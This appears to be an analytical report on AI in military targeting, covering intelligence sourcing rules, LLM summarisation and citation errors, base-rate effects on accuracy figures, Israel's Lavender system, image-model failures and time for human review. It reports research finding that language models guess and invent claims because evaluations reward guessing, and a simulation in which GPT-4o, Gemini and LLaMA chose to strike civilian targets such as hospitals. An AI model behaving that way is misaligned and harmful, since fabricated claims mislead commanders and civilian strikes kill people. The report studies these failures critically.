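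Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets the main standards. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, consider other explanations, and say when their view has changed. They must also use fixed terms for probability: "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Counting the warehouse informant three times changes the wording from "unlikely" to "very likely".

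Directive 203 separates likelihood from the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement, and analysts may not put both in one sentence. An analyst could write that a warehouse probably holds missile parts, then add in a second sentence that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one man's account. The distinction is helpful, but the National Intelligence University notes that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently, and one agency's "high confidence" may be weaker than another's.

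Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires analysts to add a numbered note wherever a judgement depends on a source. The note should cite the "most original source" that has the information in usable form. Analysts must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as its age, access, possible motives and the risk of deception. They should also add a statement explaining which sources matter most and which are "meaningfully corroborative or conflicting".

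That last statement is the best protection against double counting, but Directive 206 only "strongly" encourages it. The directive also has several exceptions that matter for targeting:

- Agencies may change or remove source details in versions for readers with lower clearances.
- In a crisis, or in urgent or unit-level military operations, a product can go out without full sourcing if the agency reissues it with the sources within 30 days. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, that allows roughly 10,000 strikes.
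- The rules cover only types of product that the agencies have put on a central list. A database can count as an analytic product, but an entry in a target folder is covered only if its type is on the list.

It is not publicly known how often agencies used the 30-day exception during the war, or which targeting products are on the list.

A report can carry an unclassified identifier that stays on it after an agency has removed everything else. If two summaries cite the same identifier, a program can recognise that they used the same report. ODNI also has a technical specification for recording citations, partly so that agencies can see how often others use their information. But two reports from one informant have different identifiers, so matching identifiers would detect repeated use of one report but not several reports from a single informant, such as Curveball.

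### Which of these rules an AI-written product can meet

ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), requires agencies, where relevant, to design AI so that their staff can follow the older Directives 203 and 206. Agencies must keep inputs traceable to outputs "to the maximum extent practicable", and staff remain accountable for analysis that uses AI. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced data, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent it.

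The table compares the main demands of Directives 203 and 206 with what a language model can do.

| Demand | Can an AI-written product meet it? |
|---|---|
| Use the standard probability terms (203) | Yes, in form; the model may still choose the wrong term |
| Keep evidence apart from judgement (203) | Partly; a summary can turn a source's opinion into a fact |
| Consider other explanations (203) | Partly; a model can list them quickly, but a list does not show that anyone weighed them |
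| Cite the most original source (206) | Only if the system can open the original and not just a shortened copy |
| Describe a source's age, access and motives (206) | Only if the description is still in the text |
| Say which sources truly corroborate each other (206, encouraged) | Only if the system can tell which reports share an origin |

The last three demands depend mostly on access, and a human analyst with the same shortened reports couldn't meet them either. A model with access to every compartment could do better than most people, because it could compare wording, dates and unusual details across thousands of reports and detect that "a source with access" and "a local official" always know the same things.

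However, classification rules limit this solution. Under Directive 505, if an AI system could reasonably reveal the classified data it has been exposed to, its outputs take the highest classification and most restrictive markings of all that data, unless existing guidance justifies different ones. A model given data from every compartment may therefore produce a warning that the targeting analyst is not cleared to read. An agency can avoid this by giving the model less data, but then the model cannot detect the shared informant.

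The rules are more specific for public and commercial information. In December 2024, ODNI issued a standard that covers how analysts should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI services, according to Federal News Network. Under such a rule, a soldier's public video and a chatbot's description of it are different sources. Without that distinction, analysts can mistake an AI summary saved in a database for a new report, creating circular reporting even within a single agency.

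The status of Directive 505 has been uncertain since June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security "and associated guidance". Directive 505 was written to advance the 2024 memorandum and takes its minimum risk-management rules from it. But the directive's legal authority comes from statutes and an older executive order, and NSPM-11 does not name it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list of public directives, still included Directive 505 in July 2026 and showed no replacement.

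The White House also ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, by early September, and told agencies to update their own guidance afterwards. ODNI was already drafting a framework earlier in the year to speed up the agencies' use of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). In a commentary with Nguyen, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the new memorandum. The memorandum requires reliable and tested AI but has no rule about tracing a statement to its source. The basic duties for human analysts remain, because Directives 203 and 206 do not depend on the 2024 memorandum and the director of national intelligence reapproved the analytic standards in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic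 Standards*.

### Invented claims, lost caveats and bad citations

Language models sometimes invent claims, adding to the errors already in the reports. This happens partly because of how companies train and test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that most tests give a model no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model scores better by guessing. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warns that such models make false analysis sound persuasive, which makes commanders and analysts more likely to accept it.

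Dropped caveats are harder to notice in an AI summary than invented claims. Suppose a report reads, "A source with indirect access, who is seeking resettlement, said in 2019 that the warehouse might hold missile parts." A model shortens this to "The warehouse holds missile parts" and cites the report. The citation leads to a real document about the right building, but the summary omits the date, the source's motive and indirect access, and the word "might", all of which analysts should preserve under Directive 206.

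Peters and Chin-Yee measured a similar problem in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts to see whether the summaries made broader claims than the research supported. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overly broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Most models made such claims even when explicitly asked for accuracy, so an instruction to "keep all caveats" may not be enough.

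Small losses also add up when one summary feeds another. If each stage keeps a given caveat 90 per cent of the time, the caveat survives three stages 73 per cent of the time and five stages 59 per cent of the time. A report might easily pass through three stages, for example a summary of the interview, a summary of all reports on the site and a briefing for the commander.

A cited source may also fail to support the claim attached to it. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues put 800 medical questions to seven models. They compared about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources using an automated checker, which they validated against doctors' judgements. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did comparatively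 well, but about 30 per cent of its individual statements were unsupported.

AI assistants have similar problems with news. In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 per cent, and major accuracy errors affected 20 per cent.

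People make these mistakes too. A 2015 review of medical journals by Jergas and Baethge found errors in about a quarter of references, and serious errors in about 12 per cent. The methods differ too much for a direct comparison with the AI results, but the fair standard for a model is still the analyst it replaces. A model's errors are harder to catch because it can write so much more. An analyst who writes five summaries a day and gets one citation in ten wrong leaves colleagues a manageable number of errors to find, while a model with the same error rate could produce 5,000 summaries in a morning.

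### From public documents to secret ones

These tests show what kinds of errors to expect in summaries of classified intelligence, but not how often those errors would occur. Companies have also replaced the tested models with newer ones.

Some differences favour the military. A chatbot that searches the web may pick up satire, old news or a copied article, and such searches could have caused many of the faults in the broadcasters' test. A closed military database contains no satirical websites, and its reports have standard headings and dates. The software can also limit the model to a fixed set of documents and require a source link for each sentence.

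Other differences between medical and intelligence sources make the task harder. A model is trained on many public articles about aspirin, so its answer may be right even if the citation is poor. For a particular warehouse, it has only the reports to draw on. Those reports are full of code names and abbreviations, and some sources are trying to deceive the reader, which is uncommon in medical journals. The medical researchers could also open the pages that the models cited, but a targeting analyst may not have access to the compartment that holds a cited report.

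The Pentagon is discussing plans for companies to train military versions of their models on classified data, according to OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Such training would be new, and it could make claims even harder to trace. When a model reads a report to answer a question, the software can log which report it read, but if the model absorbed the report in training, along with millions of others, there may be no document to cite. The model might also cite a report it has just found for a claim it actually learned in training.

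The best test would use real classified reports. Cleared analysts could take several hundred old cases in which the truth later became known, trace each report to its origin, and compare the model's summaries with those of experienced colleagues. They could also plant a few duplicated sources to test whether the model and the colleagues detect them. The armed forces could publish the error rates without releasing the reports, but no such figures are public.

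### Asking a chatbot to rank targets

Klare and Defense One disagree about how much Claude contributed to choosing targets, and other accounts do not settle the question. The MIT Technology Review report that OODA Loop summarises mentions analysing targets in Iran as one use of models like Claude. The Brennan Center writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to recommend hundreds of targets in Iran, rank them by importance and evaluate whether attacking them would be legal. It adds that Claude, as part of Maven, speeds up this analysis, but does not specify whether Claude or other software ranks the targets.

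If an officer asks a chatbot to rank a list of possible targets, double-counting can change the order. For example, suppose the warehouse has an importance of 10 and three reports behind it, and a radar station has an importance of 6 and two reports. A simple method multiplies each target's importance by the probability that it is what the analysts think it is, with the same 10 per cent starting point and factor of five for each report.

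| Target | Importance | Score if all reports are independent | Score if the warehouse reports share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 10 | 9.3 | 3.6 |
| Radar station | 6 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The warehouse ranks first by a wide margin until someone finds out about the informant, then drops to second. No public source shows that Maven calculates scores like this. A chatbot may not calculate a score at all, and may instead respond to how often and how firmly the documents describe a target as important. That could be worse, because repeated claims and lost caveats would both push a target up the list, and the officer would have no formula to correct.

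A ranked list such as "Warehouse: 1, radar station: 2" also contains less information than the summaries behind it, with no source descriptions or probabilities. The officer could ask the model for its reasons, but its explanation would come from the same reports and might not match how it produced the ranking. Showing the number of separate origins beside each target would be more useful, with "unknown" where nobody has established it. Many entries would probably be "unknown", but the officer could at least see which targets to check first.

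Analysts may also lack the time to check what a claim rests on. The Brennan Center reports that media investigations found Israeli forces did not sufficiently corroborate AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because analysts were under immense pressure to approve them quickly. An analyst can find a second report in seconds, but finding out whether it comes from a different source may take a call to another agency, and the person who answers may not be allowed to say.

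## Error rates and confidence scores in target nominations

An analyst who has no time to trace a nomination to its sources has to rely on how often the system is right in general. Armies rarely publish that figure, and when one becomes public, it is often a single percentage such as "90 per cent accurate". That percentage could describe a system that is nearly always right about the people it flags or one that is usually wrong about them.

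A false positive is a wrong nomination, such as a furniture warehouse flagged as a missile store. A false negative is a real target that the system misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct, and recall is the share of real targets that the system flags.

### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

Suppose an army scores a million people, of whom 1 per cent, or 10,000, belong to an armed group. Its system flags 90 per cent of the members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,000 members and 9,900 other people, so only about 48 per cent of those flagged are members. If 20 per cent of the million belonged to the group, about 96 per cent of those flagged by the same system would be members.

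| | 1% are members | 20% are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 9,000 | 180,000 |
| Members missed | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Non-members flagged | 9,900 | 8,000 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 48% | 96% |
| All people classified correctly | 98.9% | 97.2% |

The software is identical in both columns. Only the base rate, the share of members in the population, has changed. If *s* is that share, *r* the recall and *f* the share of non-members that the system wrongly flags, then

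precision = *s* × *r* ÷ (*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

When members are rare, even a small *f* applies to a large number of people. An official could truthfully call the system in the first column 90 per cent accurate, meaning its recall, or 99 per cent accurate, meaning the share of all people it classifies correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would also be 99 per cent accurate by the second measure. For a person on the list, the relevant figure is the share of flagged people who are members, which is 48 per cent.

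### Thresholds and confidence scores

Most systems produce a score, and people choose the threshold above which a score counts as a nomination. Suppose the army in the first column lowers its threshold so that the system flags 97 per cent of members and 3 per cent of non-members. The system then finds 700 more members but wrongly flags 19,800 more non-members. Overall precision falls from 48 to 25 per cent, but only about 3 per cent of the newly flagged people are members.

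A person's score of 90 out of 100 may mean only that they rank higher than someone with a score of 80, not that the nomination has a 90 per cent probability of being correct. A model is well calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its outputs are right. For example, about 900 of every 1,000 detections that it scores at 90 per cent are correct.

A calibrated confidence score can become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose engineers test the system on a group in which 20 per cent are members, and attach a score of 96 per cent to every flag, which is correct for that group. If the army then runs the system on a population in which 1 per cent are members, each flag will still show 96 per cent, although only 48 per cent of the flags are right.

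Good calibration is also not enough to make a system useful. A program that gave each of the million people a 1 per cent chance of membership would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the army decide whom to investigate.

### Lavender and the Gospel

The fullest account of a system that scores people is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Its main sources are six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and had first-hand experience using AI to generate targets.

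According to these officers, Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The army trained it on data about known operatives, and it then searched the rest of the population for similar features.

No full public list of these features exists. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. It suggests using photos, phone contacts, social media connections and battlefield information. Its examples of features that could raise a person's score include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Changing phones and moving house become much weaker evidence in a war, when civilians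 lose or share their phones and flee their homes.

The threshold changed during the war. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that superiors kept demanding more targets, and that on days when too few people scored high enough, the army attacked people with lower scores. At its peak the system marked 37,000 people. B. said that when the definition of an operative was broader, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers.

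About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found that it was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. From then on, the sources said, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the system had marked someone.

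B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. At that pace, 20 officers could review all 37,000 names in about ten hours, but at an hour per name they would need six months of ten-hour days. The quick check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a civilian man. Such short reviews also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

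The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a written reply to *The Guardian*. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike.

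The denial about AI is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold, and that the army had used the system in May 2021. He stressed that people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

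The disagreement about human review is different, because both sides could be partly right. The directives may require an independent examination, as the IDF's reply says, while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it, as they report. The officers' testimony deserves considerable weight because several gave similar accounts and some, including B., defended the system. However, they are anonymous, and outsiders cannot compare their statements with the system's logs.

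The officers also disagree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two, but the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists at about the end of that period. Another said the army added everyone on the lists to its tracking systems a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many attacks relied on Lavender alone.

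A separate system, the Gospel, marks buildings and structures that the army says militants use. Errors about buildings differ from errors about people, because a flat that militants used in September may house only a displaced family in October. The +972 investigation gives no error rate for the Gospel. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says its author had first argued that the Gospel had a fairly limited role in targeting, but that the later reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions. It concludes that Israel's use of AI in the war was more about speed than accuracy.

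### What the Lavender sample could show

The staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already marked, so the 90 per cent figure is an estimate of precision. It already reflects how rare militants are in the population, and reducing it with the base-rate calculation would count that rarity twice. If the figure was correct and held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 marked people were misidentified.

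That standard would have been hard to maintain. If Lavender scored about two million non-members, 3,700 errors would mean it wrongly marked only one in 540. If that rate rose to one in 100, for example because the army lowered the threshold or the war changed how civilians used their phones, there would be 20,000 errors and precision would fall to about 62 per cent. The early sample could not detect such a change later, and it did not measure how many militants Lavender missed.

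Hamas does not publish a list of its fighters, so the reviewers had to compare Lavender's judgement of who was a member with their own, which they probably based on much of the same intelligence. This was a bigger problem than chance, which in a random sample of 300 would typically shift the result by only about three percentage points either way.

Suppose that 240 of the 300 people in a sample are members. The reviewers confirm all 240, but they also confirm 30 of the other 60 because they are misled by the same intercepted calls as the system. They would report 270 correct results, or 90 per cent, when the true figure is 80 per cent. Among 37,000 people, the reviewers' figure would imply 3,700 errors instead of 7,400. A larger sample would not help, because the reviewers would keep making the same mistake.

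The accuracy rate also depends on who counts as a member. The staff reportedly checked for "affiliation with Hamas", which also governed Gaza and employed police and civil defence workers. A person who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Internal Security Ministry. If 60 of the 270 people in the example were police officers or civil defence workers, the system would be 90 per cent accurate at finding people affiliated with Hamas but 70 per cent accurate at finding fighters. In its reply, the IDF described a narrower category of lawful targets, limited to members of an organised armed group and people who directly participate in hostilities.

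Checking a sample of names may also miss errors that arise later. According to B., Lavender's most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else, and the army bombed that person at home. A reviewer could correctly confirm that the phone's original owner was a militant without learning that someone else now had it.

The army could have run a better test without knowing everyone's true status. It could have mixed marked and unmarked people, hidden the scores from reviewers and given them evidence that Lavender had not used, such as captured membership records. Separate counts for fighters, civilian employees and "cannot tell" would have kept reviewers from counting uncertain cases as confirmed. Reviewing unmarked people would also have given the army a rough estimate of how many militants the system missed.

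### Why image models fail in new conditions

Vehicle identifications are easier to check than claims of group membership, because an analyst can usually look at the picture. But a computer-vision model learns statistical links between pixels and labels, and some of these links may have nothing to do with the object. If nearly every tank in the training images stands on sand, the sand can become part of the pattern for "tank".

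In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test of an experimental model. The model had been trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It was then tested on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The model was right only about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence was 90 per cent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. If it had been well calibrated, its confidence would have fallen along with its accuracy.

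Confidence scores can be high even for unfamiliar objects because many models divide the total score among only the labels they were trained on. A model trained to recognize only "missile" and "truck" may give a water tank a high score for "missile" because the tank looks even less like a truck.

Changes of terrain have caused similar failures. In an interview with The Wire China, Katrina Manson said that models that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the models had trouble with snow. They also could not tell intact tanks from ones that had lost their turrets, so they were no use for assessing damage.

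After detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent, American staff gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their models. The scores then began to recover. This is good evidence that retraining works, but it took time and many new images. At the start of a war in a new place, staff may have to use the model before such images exist. It is also much harder to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from many angles than to photograph pedestrians for a driverless car.

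Weather can remove the detail that a model depends on. Even a drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera can make it lose track of another vessel, Manson said. The small size of objects in satellite images is another problem. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) in 2025, told The Cipher Brief that a face fills about 80 per cent of the picture at an airport passport camera, while the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02 per cent of a satellite image.

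The base-rate problem also recurs when a model searches large areas for small objects. Suppose a model examines a million squares of satellite imagery, 100 of which contain a missile launcher. With 90 per cent recall and false alarms in 1 per cent of the other squares, it flags 90 squares with launchers and 9,999 without. Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The flags would make a very poor target list, but they can still be useful because they reduce the number of squares analysts have to check from a million to about 10,000.

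An enemy can cause both kinds of error on purpose. Camouflage produces false negatives by hiding the features that a model has learned, and decoys produce false positives by copying them. If an army sets up three convincing decoys for every real launcher, a model that cannot tell them apart will have a precision of at most 25 per cent, however well it performed in tests without decoys. Whitworth wants several kinds of evidence to overlap before analysts identify a target. That makes deception harder, but a decoy may also contain a heater and a radar reflector to imitate a real launcher on infrared and radar sensors.

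### The public accuracy figures for US systems

The 2024 figures of 60 per cent for Maven and 84 per cent for human analysts remain the best-known comparison, and Air Force Times still cited them in 2026. The published record, including these figures, is short and incomplete.

| Test or use | Reported result | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force experiment, described in 2021 | About 25% right, with 90% confidence | Number of images |
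| Maven models in the Philippines | 30% or lower | Date, types of object |
| Maven models in Ukraine, from 2022 | 10–30%, then some recovery | Level after retraining |
| Maven in Pentagon data, published 2024 | About 60%; below 30% in bad conditions | Recall or precision, types of object |

Manson says that Maven's early team struggled to measure its models because it had no baseline for human analysts. Some members also thought it unfair to compare the two, because software can search areas that no human team could cover. Suppose each image contains one vehicle, and analysts have time to examine 500 images. If they find 84 per cent of the vehicles, they find 420. A model with 60 per cent recall that examines 10,000 such images finds 6,000, but it misses a larger share of the vehicles and may also produce thousands of false alarms.

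More recent public statements are mostly about speed. In April 2025 Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the models ran, and that delays had fallen by 80 per cent. In May he said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time between detecting and attacking a target from hours to minutes in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). He added that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" about targets in an hour. At that rate, a cell of 20 people, like the US Army corps's team that used Maven, would have 72 seconds per decision if each person decided alone.

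NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* mentions improving Maven's models to "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects. It gives no error rates and does not specify the objects or conditions, so it does not show whether Maven has overtaken the analysts in the 2024 comparison.

In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels and train models on them. In 2025 staff showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) say such models could do this only some of the time. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want.

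People in the military have argued to Manson that weaker models might be acceptable in a war at sea, because nearly every ship left in an area would be hostile once civilian ships had had time to leave. The same model would be right more often with this higher base rate of enemy vessels, but it would be no better at recognising a fishing boat. The crew of a fishing boat that failed to leave would depend entirely on an officer noticing that it was civilian.

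Accuracy figures from the war against Iran would be more useful than any of these. According to Klare, the White House claimed that all of the more than 13,000 targets were legitimate military ones, while critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors. Neither claim comes with a measured error rate. Even if 99 per cent of the targets had been correct, about 130 would have been wrong. The current models' precision, recall and thresholds for different objects and weather conditions remain secret. One good reason is that an enemy who knew when a model failed could recreate those conditions.

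Less is known about other countries. Air Force Times reported that every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it left the final decision to strike to a human operator because the risk of harming civilians was otherwise too high.

### Language models and the choice of targets

Error rates are harder to define for language models than for image models. If an image model labels something a tank, an operator can check the sensor data to see whether it is one. But Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that nobody can know in advance whether a plan will work. The outcome may not show whether the plan was sound either, since a failed plan may have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on a false pattern. Intelligence about an enemy's intentions can remain disputed even after a war.

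Reviewers can still identify some errors. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on an Air Force experiment in which AI systems produced plans faster than people did, but not all of the plans were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, so a reviewer needed expertise to catch them. An official involved expected later versions to make fewer errors.

Another approach is to give a model a clear choice between lawful and unlawful actions and count its choices. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air conflict. Each turn, a country could take up to three of 30 actions, from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the strikes were on military targets, five on civilian ones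 such as a hospital or refugee camp, and five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians.

Drinkall ran 30 simulations on each of three models, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Every model chose civilian targets in some of its simulations.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
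|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to attack a civilian target at least once. The difference between the other two could have been due to chance. The region had no clear effect on strikes on civilian targets. The models did not differ significantly in how often they attacked dual-use sites. Attacking such sites can be lawful but requires a careful assessment of the harm to civilians.

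Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three real attacks on similar targets. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one question per scenario would not have revealed this increase.

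Like "90 per cent accurate", these percentages need careful reading. Six countries, each with three actions in each of 14 turns, can take up to 252 actions per run. If they used all of them, LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target in 1.4 per cent of its actions and Gemini-2.5 in 0.4 per cent. Random choices would have produced 42 civilian strikes per run, so the models clearly avoided most of them. But each civilian strike was an explicit choice to bomb something like a hospital or a religious gathering, and a human officer who proposed that even once in 252 decisions would cause alarm.

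The results do not predict how Maven behaves. The models had no special military training, companies have since released newer ones, and each model played a government rather than advising an officer. Half of the available actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. Drinkall also did not compare the models with human players. The strongest finding is that models can differ considerably in the same situation. Replacing one with another, as the Pentagon did with Claude in 2026, may therefore change the targets officers see, although Drinkall did not test Claude.

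The simulation also labelled every target correctly, so it tested whether a model would attack a correctly labelled hospital. In Minab, the record described a school as part of a naval base. A model that refused every civilian target in Drinkall's test could still have put that school on a target list. Researchers could test for this by giving some civilian sites outdated military labels, adding clues such as a school website, and counting how often models and experienced officers identified the conflict.

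## What a commander can check before approving a target

After software scores and ranks a target nomination, a person has to approve or reject it. That person can catch a mistake only if the screen shows some sign of it and they have time to look.

### What appears on the screen

Public descriptions of targeting software mention map markers, images, confidence scores, written summaries and ranked lists. The Gospel, the Israeli system that marks buildings, reportedly adds an estimate of civilian casualties, although RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* doubts that the army uses AI that sophisticated and autonomous. Each item helps a commander answer only one question.

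| On the screen | What it helps a reviewer judge | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Map marker | Where the site is and what is near it | When someone last confirmed what the site is |
| Image | What the site looked like on one day | The date, and older images to compare |
| Confidence score | How strongly the model favours its label | The model's version and its test results in similar conditions |
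| Summary | The main claims about the site | The raw reports, especially those in other compartments |
| Ranked list | Which targets the software puts first | The targets and labels that the software rejected |

Secrecy explains only some of these gaps. An agency may have good reason to keep an informant's full report from a targeting officer, but designers could put the date of an image and the version of a model beside the marker, since these reveal very little to someone who already has a clearance.

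A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to decide whether to approve a target. An ally's model has recommended the target with a score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff have studied the site for 16 hours, but the commander has never met them. The military lawyer has 30 seconds to give advice. The score is of little help unless the commander knows that the model is well calibrated for this kind of target.

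The options that an AI system rejected are the hardest omissions for a commander to notice. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left and whose screen shows a single building highlighted by AI. The commander can refuse to strike it but cannot compare it with buildings the AI left out, one of which might have served the same purpose with less danger to civilians. Labels can have the same problem. If an image model gives a building 0.55 for "barracks" and 0.40 for "school", a screen that shows only the top label hides the score for "school", which is the best reason to look again.

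### How much time there is

Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift and share 1,000 target nominations a day. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or about 14 minutes per nomination. If meals, handovers and meetings take a quarter of the shift, about 11 minutes remain. If two people had to check every nomination, each would have about five minutes for it. If a single commander then had to approve all 1,000 within 12 hours, he or she would have about 43 seconds for each decision.

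Real staffing is secret, so this is only an illustration. Many targets also come from lists that staffs prepared long before, so analysts may already have spent days on them. At the Iran war's average of about 340 targets a day, the same 20 people would have 42 minutes for each. That is far more than the 20 seconds reported for Lavender, though *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

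In 14 minutes, a reviewer can read a summary, compare two images and look up the building on a civilian map, which might have been enough to find the school in Minab. Finding out whether two reports come from the same informant would probably take longer.

Reviewers can spend more time on some cases than on others. If they gave 900 routine cases five minutes each, they would have 99 minutes for each of the other 100. Choosing those 100 is difficult. A reviewer who sorted by label would have put the Minab school among the routine cases. It would be safer to sort by the age of the latest image, the number of separate sources and the distance to the nearest known civilian building, because a wrong label does not affect the first two and may not affect the third.

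### Too much trust or too little

Reviewers can also misjudge a recommendation when they have time to review it. Automation bias makes them accept bad recommendations, while algorithm aversion makes them reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues illustrate algorithm aversion with the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress.

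In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested for both tendencies with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In each of ten rounds, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received a recommendation from an adviser described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

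In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets, or about one time in 12, and 18.2 per cent for the public.

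The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting advice. The paper's percentages are based on 516 easy rounds, close to the total of about 524 expected with AI advice, given five easy rounds per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it and not because they distrust the adviser.

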